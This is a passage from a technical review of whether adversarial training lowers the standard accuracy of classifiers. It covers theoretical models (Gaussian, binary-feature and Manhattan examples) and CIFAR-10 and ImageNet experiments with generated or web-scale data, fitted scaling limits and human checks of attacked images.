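| Training examples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model's standard loss | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.34 | −0.16 | −0.02 |

More data makes this model less accurate, as Min and colleagues claim for a strong adversary. In a small sample, u sometimes exceeds 1.2 by chance, and the learner then keeps a useful positive weight. In a larger sample, u is more reliably near 1, so the learner discards the coordinate. The drop in accuracy is therefore not caused by the number of examples available to the adversary.

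Each discarded coordinate causes a lasting increase in loss of μW, half the limit given by Chen and colleagues. When ε = μ, u is equally likely to fall above or below ε in large samples, and the lasting increase is μW/2. In this case the exact loss still falls with n, contrary to the theorem of Min and colleagues.

When coordinates have different means, robust training can ignore some of them permanently and others only until it has enough data. Suppose two coordinates have means 2 and 1, both with σ = 2, and ε = 1.2. With unlimited data, standard training gives both the same weight and reaches 85.6% standard accuracy, while robust training uses only the first and reaches 84.1%.

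None of these perturbations is strictly consistent, even when ε is small, because the classes overlap and any shift in x changes the probability of each label. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9, 31% of inputs lie close enough to zero for the adversary to move them to the side where the other class is more likely. The trade-off still disappears with unlimited data. By the earlier argument, consistent perturbations guarantee that the two objectives share an optimum, but the objectives can also share one when the perturbations are not consistent.

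Once ε exceeds μ, the adversary can move each class's mean past the midpoint between the two means. At ε = 2μ it can swap the two class distributions completely, as with the weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. In the 2021 version, Min and colleagues say that practical attacks usually do not exceed the signal, and that they included the strong regime mainly for completeness.

### Features with only two values

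Chen and colleagues also analyse a model in which each coordinate equals yθ with probability (1 + τ)/2 and −yθ otherwise, where τ lies between 0 and 1. Each coordinate has mean yτθ, so τθ corresponds to μ. When ε is below τθ, the gap again tends to grow and then shrink, but it oscillates from one sample size to the next.

The gap oscillates because the sample average u can take only a few values. Suppose θ = 1 and ε = 0.2. With seven examples, u can be 1/7, which is small enough that robust training sets the weight to zero. With eight examples, the possible values nearest to zero are 0 and ±0.25. Robust and standard training then agree whenever u is not zero, and neither favors a sign when u is zero. For τ = 0.5, the exact gap is therefore about 0.06 with seven examples and zero with eight.

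The gap can persist even when perturbations don't change the label. However many examples it has, a linear learner discards every coordinate with τθ below ε, even if ε is less than θ and the adversary cannot change the coordinate's sign. Nakkiran's example, where the model class is too small, is a case of this model with τ = 0.02, θ = 1 and ε = ½.

### Simulations with other losses

Min and colleagues also ran simulations that do not depend on the faulty formula. One counts classification errors directly. The data have one coordinate with μ = σ = 1, and the classifier is a threshold, with inputs above it labelled +1. Robust training moves each example by ε towards the other class and picks a threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the moved examples. Usually an interval of thresholds does equally well, so they tried picking one at random and choosing the one with the lowest test error.

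Standard error fell as the sample grew when ε was at most 0.5, apart from the first few examples. It rose when ε was above 1, and rose and then fell when ε was between 0.7 and 1. More data can therefore temporarily increase a robust classifier's standard error even when the attack is weaker than the signal, although the proof for the linear loss fails.

A likely reason is that the robust objective is almost flat when ε is close to μ. At ε = 0.9, the best threshold, 0, has a robust error of 46%, against 50% for a classifier that always gives the same label. In a small sample, the constant classifier can easily have the lower robust error. The simulation then places the threshold at or just beyond the outermost moved example, which tends to lie further out in a larger sample. Standard error rises as the threshold moves out, from 16% at 0 to 42% at 2 and 49% at 3. It falls once the sample is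 large enough to show that 0 is better.

The evidence from support vector machines is weaker. These are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which penalises every example that is not beyond a set margin on the correct side. Min and colleagues used two coordinates with mean 1 and variance 1, and added a penalty on the squared length of the weights. As n grew, the standard test loss fell for small ε and rose for large ε. The trend reversed at an ε between 0.5 and 0.7, well below the signal.

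But the test loss in this experiment was also the hinge loss, which can rise when the weight vector shrinks, even if no prediction changes. By symmetry, the robust solution with unlimited data gives both coordinates the same positive weight for any ε below 1. This is the most accurate direction possible, with 92.1% standard accuracy. The increase in test loss at ε = 0.7 therefore does not show a loss of accuracy that would persist with unlimited data.

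In one-dimensional regression with squared loss, they again found that error falls with more data when ε is below some value and rises when ε is above it. The change occurred between 0.6 and 0.8 for standard Gaussian inputs, and between 4 and 7 for inputs equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5. Min and colleagues suggest that the Poisson inputs are harder to attack because distinct values are at least 1 apart. A simpler explanation is that these inputs are larger, with a root-mean-square size of 6.4, compared with 1 for the Gaussian inputs. Relative to input size, the change comes between about 0.6 and 1.1, which overlaps the Gaussian range.

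### The Manhattan model

Min and colleagues prove a further result for classification error in a model with a blocky decision boundary. The data lie in N columns, each with one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ, and all 2N points are equally likely. The classifier chooses a boundary height for each stretch of columns and labels everything above it positive. Among the boundaries with the fewest training errors under attack, the learner takes the one closest to height zero overall.

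Standard training always returns the boundary at zero, which has no errors. Under robust training, a positive training point requires the boundary around its column to be no higher than μ − ε, so that the point stays above it when attacked. If ε is below 2μ, this height is still above −μ, so the negative point in the column is also classified correctly and the standard error is zero at every sample size.

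If ε is greater than 2μ, the boundary drops below the negative point and misclassifies it. A negative training point causes the mirror-image error. Columns absent from the training set keep a boundary at zero and have no errors, so every newly sampled column makes the classifier worse. The standard error is

½ × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

With ten columns this is 5% after one example, 33% after ten and 50% in the limit. (The appendix of the 2020 version omits the factor ½, which does not affect the theorem.)

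The harm begins exactly when the adversary can move a positive point onto the negative point in the same column. The perturbation then changes the true label, so no classifier can correctly classify both the original negative point and the moved positive one. The harm is persistent and comes from this conflict in the data. Small samples hide it only because the learner's default happens to be correct in columns it has not seen.

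### Guarantees for flexible decision boundaries

The abrupt change at ε = μ in the Gaussian example depends partly on its linear loss and limited weights. For classifiers with unrestricted decision boundaries, the October 2026 bounds by Morris and colleagues, described in the first section, allow a small loss of accuracy to persist but limit its size when attacks are small.

In a one-dimensional example with classes of unequal size, robustness reduces standard accuracy even with unlimited data. Let the class means be 1 and −1 with variance 1, and suppose that 75% of inputs belong to the positive class. The most accurate threshold is −0.55. The most robust threshold for ε = 0.2 is −0.69, because it balances the class densities at a distance ε from the boundary instead of at the boundary itself. Using the robust threshold raises the standard error from 12.7% to 12.9%. With classes of equal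 size, both thresholds would be 0, so the gap in the earlier Gaussian example disappears partly because of that example's symmetry.

The bound for smooth boundaries is proportional to ε. It improves on an earlier bound by two of the same researchers, which was of order ε^(1/(d + 2)) for input dimension d. Ignoring constants, when ε = 0.01 and d = 10, the earlier bound is 0.68 and the new one is 0.01. The new result also assumes that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so that the best classifier is unambiguous nearby.

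The finite-sample version also requires the inputs to fill a bounded region in which both classes have positive density everywhere, so Gaussian classes would have to be cut off at some distance. The guarantee then holds with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, provided the sample is large enough to put examples in nearly every small ball. If the boundary may have corners, n has to exceed roughly ε^(−3d/2). The stronger bound for smooth boundaries requires n to exceed a value slightly above ε^(−2d). With ε = 0.1, ε^(−2d) is 10,000 examples in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten, before constants. In the Gaussian example, each coordinate of the linear learner becomes reliable after a multiple of (σ/(μ − ε))² examples, whatever the dimension, but only because the model class suits the data well.

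A guarantee for separated classes depends on dimension in a similar way. Prach and Lampert consider inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube for which some classifier is perfectly robust to changes of up to δ in every coordinate. They prove that copying the label of the nearest training example gives at least 99% robust accuracy on average once n reaches 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. Standard accuracy is never lower than robust accuracy, so at that sample size this rule loses at most one percentage point of standard accuracy on average. For δ = 0.1, the requirement is 3,700 examples in two dimensions and 370 billion in ten.

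## Image classifiers: does the accuracy gap close as data grow?

For image classifiers, researchers can only estimate the limit of gap(n) from measurements at particular sample sizes. The first two attempts, in 2018 and 2019, seemed to show opposite trends. Later work used far more images and raised both standard and robust accuracy, but it rarely trained an ordinary model on the same images for comparison.

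### Two experiments with subsets

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training against attacks of several sizes, measured by Euclidean distance. With few examples, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. This advantage shrank with more examples, and past some point the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones. Training against attacks that limit the change in each pixel gave similar results.

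In their 2019 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 1,250 images to the full 50,000, with ε between 1/255 and 4/255. Every network classified all of its unaltered training images correctly, and most of the adversarially trained ones also classified more than 98% of the attacked training images correctly. The gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the subsets grew. On the full training set, the accuracies in the 2020 paper imply a remaining gap of 0.5 points at ε = 1/255 and 1.9 points at ε = 2/255.

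They left out the smallest subsets because networks trained on them classified only 20% to 50% of test images correctly. But they mention that when the training set was cut by a factor of 500, to 100 images, adversarial training could be slightly more accurate than ordinary training. This agrees with Tsipras and colleagues.

A single curve could therefore fit both experiments. The gap would start below zero, rise to a positive peak as the sample grows, and then fall. On CIFAR-10 with small ε, the peak would come early, probably at around 1,000 images or fewer. With a stronger attack, it could come later, as it does in the Gaussian gap calculation in the previous section. An experiment that stopped near the peak would then show only the rise.

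No experiment has traced the whole curve, though, and the two groups used different attacks. Each theoretical model also reproduces only part of the curve. With two Gaussian classes, the gap rises and then falls, but robust training has no initial benefit. In Gaussian regression, robust training helps at first and the gap then rises, but the gap levels off above zero. The initial benefit also depends on the attack, since robust training reduced standard accuracy in the small-sample mask experiment by Clarysse and colleagues.

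### The disagreement over MNIST

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced standard accuracy when the full MNIST training set was used. Raghunathan and colleagues, however, trained a small three-layer network on between 120 and 60,000 MNIST digits, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found no loss at any size. Adversarial training had lower test error than standard training, by the largest margin in the smallest subsets, and the two error rates converged as the data grew.

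They attribute the difference to the random initial weights. With the weights used in the earlier work, adversarial training had not converged even after many passes through the data. They switched to Xavier initialisation, which scales the initial weights to the size of each layer so that signals neither grow too large nor fade as they pass through the network. Adversarial training then converged faster and reached the same robust accuracy without losing standard accuracy. Ordinary training worked equally well with either initialisation.

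So at least one published trade-off probably resulted from a failure of optimisation. The convex staircase example was designed to exclude this possibility, which is much harder to exclude for networks. But the correction covers only MNIST. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can undo much of an attack by rounding them, which may make robustness possible with unusually little loss of accuracy. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, both groups found that adversarial training reduces standard accuracy.

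### An extrapolation from small perturbations

The 2019 paper concludes that more data "should eliminate the tradeoff in CIFAR-10". Raghunathan and colleagues repeat this in 2020, though they word it more cautiously in one place. The conclusion is an extrapolation from a trend measured over only a fortyfold range of sample sizes.

The gap in percentage points can also shrink simply because both networks make fewer mistakes. At ε = 2/255 on the full training set, the adversarially trained network still made 36% more mistakes than the ordinary one.

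Another weakness of the subset experiments is that their attacks were small. The largest ε was 4/255, half the usual value for CIFAR-10. At the usual 8/255, the accuracy gap with the full training set is about eight points. Larger perturbations are also more likely to change what an image shows. A gap that vanishes at 1/255 could therefore persist at 8/255.

CIFAR-100 provides a rough check at the larger ε. It has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has only a tenth of the examples. Among models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. This is what a shortage of data would produce, but the classes are also harder to tell apart, and ordinary networks make more mistakes on them too. (Bunzel's average for all the CIFAR-100 models is larger,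 at 17.5 points, but at least one of its baselines, 95.34%, appears to be an accuracy on CIFAR-10.)

### Training on generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so extending the curve to larger training sets requires another source of images. Robust self-training used 500,000 unlabelled images from the web and removed about 40% of the gap. Image generators can supply many more. Gowal and colleagues (2021) were among the first to show that adversarial training benefits from large sets of generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues used 50 million generated images and reached 70.69% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 with a network of 267 million parameters.

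Bartoldson and colleagues went further, training their best model on the original images mixed with 300 million distinct generated ones. The table compares two of their networks with recent baselines from *ExGrad* (2026) that were trained on the original images alone. All the networks used ε = 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

| Network | Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
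|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, narrow | 50,000 real | 83.0% | 49.1% |
| 34 layers, wide | 50,000 real | 85.7% | 51.8% |
| 82 layers, 79 million parameters | real and generated | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| 94 layers | real and 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Plain adversarial training on the original images is no more accurate on unaltered images in 2026 than it was in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3%. The improvement since then has come from other changes. Ordinary networks of similar design, trained on the 50,000 real images, reach 95.3% to 96.0% in Bunzel's list of references. The gap to these networks is about 10 points in the second row and about 2 in the last.

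This comparison favours the robust models, because the ordinary networks were trained without generated images. In the self-training experiments, the standard model gained 1.2 points from the extra web images. If the ordinary networks gained as much from extra data, the remaining gap would be about 3 points. The gap also depends on which ordinary model is the reference. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model of any architecture in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, almost six points above the last row.

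The larger networks also account for part of the improvement. The first two rows of the table use the same data, and the larger network's standard accuracy is 2.7 points higher. But the model that set the 2023 record was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore predicted that a smaller network would beat it with the same computing budget. The 82-layer network in the table did so by 0.9 points of robust accuracy, with less than a third as many parameters.

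Generated images also differ from fresh samples of the true distribution, because the generator itself learned from CIFAR-10 and its errors carry over into the images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. Their worst generator scored 35.5 and their best 1.65. Better images gave a lower loss for the same amount of computing. When the images were poor, adding more soon stopped helping, and most extra computing power was better used on a larger network.

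Good generated images can almost fully replace real ones, at least at this scale. One model trained only on generated images reached 93.3% standard accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, mentioned in the first section, is a 94-layer network of the same type with an extra processing step after training. It is slightly more robust than the network in the last row and has almost the same standard accuracy. The comparison is from July 2026, but it uses RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest model is from 2024.

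### A billion images from the web

ImageNet allows a test with real photographs. Its usual training set has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and attacks on it usually use ε = 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added images from a larger labelled version of ImageNet and from two captioned web collections, the larger of which has about 1.3 billion images. To limit computation, they trained mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack and used full-size images and three-step attacks only at the end.

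Their experiments with a single network type, the vision transformer ViT-L/16, separate the effect of data from the effect of model size. The last column gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack.

| Additional training images | Training examples processed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 billion | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| 13 million | 0.29 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
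| 13 million | 0.83 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| 400 million | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |

Only the first two rows differ in data alone. With equally long training, using about ten times as many images raised standard accuracy by 0.8 points. Longer training also helped, but its benefits soon diminished when only the original images were used. More data and longer training together can therefore make a robust network of fixed size 5.5 points more accurate on ordinary images. Standard and robust accuracy were both still rising at the largest scale.

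The largest model in the paper, which has a billion parameters and was trained on the billion-image collection, reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A smaller transformer trained on the same data had the same standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 1.2 points lower, so the extra parameters improved only robustness.

An ordinary model would also have improved with a thousand times more images, but the paper does not include one trained on that much data. The best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, CoCa, also learned from web-scale data and reaches 91.0%, 7.1 points above the largest robust model. On ImageNet, Bunzel found an average gap of 8.5 points between robust models and ordinary ones of the same architecture, and 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional images. These results give no sign that the gap largely disappears at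 web scale, but CoCa differs from the robust model in design as well as training, so robustness cannot account for all 7.1 points.

Bunzel's figures also show that the gap can shrink without more data. The average standard accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best accuracy among ordinary models rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap fell from 25 to 14 points. Almost none of the robust models used extra images, so larger networks and better training methods must account for nearly all of the narrowing.

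### Models that learn from captions

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing no loss of standard accuracy. They adversarially trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, without training on labelled examples of them. Their robust version, ΔCLIP, was trained on the same billion-image web collection and reached 74.8% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% under attacks with ε = 4/255. Three ordinary CLIP models had standard accuracies between 72.8% and 76.6%. The one they tested under attack had 0% accuracy.

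But the ordinary models were smaller and had learned from about 400 million images each, a third as many as ΔCLIP. They would probably have been more accurate if they had matched its size and training data, so robust training probably still reduces accuracy, by an amount this comparison can't measure. The models' relative accuracy also varies between data sets. ΔCLIP was more accurate than all three ordinary models on photographs of cars, at 91.7%, but it reached only 37.8% on satellite images, where each of them exceeded 61%.

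The same experiments give some evidence that robust training reduces accuracy more when the training data are narrow. Two earlier methods briefly train an ordinary CLIP model against attacks, using only ImageNet. In the versions trained at ε = 4/255, standard accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 74.9% with one method and 70.8% with the other. On ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in unusual positions, it fell from 68.9% to 39.6% and 43.9%, respectively, while ΔCLIP reached 63.3%. The researchers suggest that the earlier methods overfit to ImageNet, but ΔCLIP also differs from them in size and was robustly trained from the start.

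The second half of the paper has a better-controlled comparison, in which ΔCLIP supplies the image features for LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers tuned this combination on the same question-answering data without attacks, with attacks of size 4/255, and with attacks of size 8/255. Accuracy on one set of questions about unaltered pictures was 75.9%, 74.1% and 69.4% respectively. Robust tuning therefore reduced standard accuracy, and more so with a larger ε, even though the image model had already been trained on a billion images. The adversarial versions also adjusted the image model slightly, while the standard recipe leaves it fixed. The amount of tuning data did not vary, so the drop in accuracy could still come from having too little of it.

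### Fitted limits for robust accuracy

No data set is unlimited, but a formula fitted to many training runs can suggest where a curve is heading. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 images from several generators, in amounts from 5 to 100 million, so that almost every run saw each image only once. They modelled the test loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is the cost of a network that is too small, the second is the cost of too little data, and E is what remains when both are unlimited. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The fitted formula predicted the losses for two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit.

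E, the estimated loss that would remain even with unlimited images, was about 0.55 for one of the better generators and 0.48 or 0.52 for a perfect one, depending on the version of the formula. The difference estimates the loss caused by the generator's errors. The rest would remain even with perfect images and corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The loss in the formula combines errors on unaltered and attacked images, so it sets no separate limit on standard accuracy. Standard accuracy is never below robust accuracy, so a robust accuracy of 90% is compatible with any standard accuracy from 90% to 100%. The eventual drop in standard accuracy could therefore be anywhere from zero to ten points.

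The extrapolation also goes far beyond the experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. All their experiments together used a little over 10²² operations. They also tested only one family of networks on one data set, and a better architecture could have a different limit.

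### Images that no longer fit their labels

The 90% limit may come from the images themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three members of the team then classified both the original and attacked versions, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked ones. If people had classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the fitted limit.

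The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, or one confident person, gave it the original label. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, which misled both the network and most of the people. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

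The agreement between 90.5% and the fitted limit may be partly a coincidence. The attacks targeted the network rather than the human participants, who might have done worse against attacks designed for them. There were also only three participants, all from the same research team. Still, the study shows that perturbations of 8/255 are not always consistent, and the argument that standard and robust training share an optimum relies on them being consistent, or nearly so.

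Inconsistent perturbations, however, force a choice between standard accuracy and robustness only if an attack can change natural images of different classes into the same image. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in CIFAR-10's training set are more than three times too far apart for this, so a classifier could be accurate and robust even on the images that an attack can make look like something else. A larger sample might contain a closer pair, and with unlimited photographs some pairs could be close enough to force the choice.

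Invalid images can also reduce accuracy in a more practical way, by interfering with training. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that attacks during training create such images too. The network is then trained to label a cat-like picture "horse", which may damage what it learns about both animals. More data would not correct this, because every additional image can be altered in the same way.

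If inconsistent perturbations are part of the problem, the gap should be smaller for weaker attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it is. RobustBench also ranks models against Euclidean attacks of length 0.5, whereas changing every colour value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. For these weaker attacks, Bunzel found an average gap of 3.5 points between robust models and ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture. The most robust model had a robust accuracy of 87.3% and a standard accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary network closest to it in design. However, that ordinary network is smaller and was trained on the original 50,000 images.
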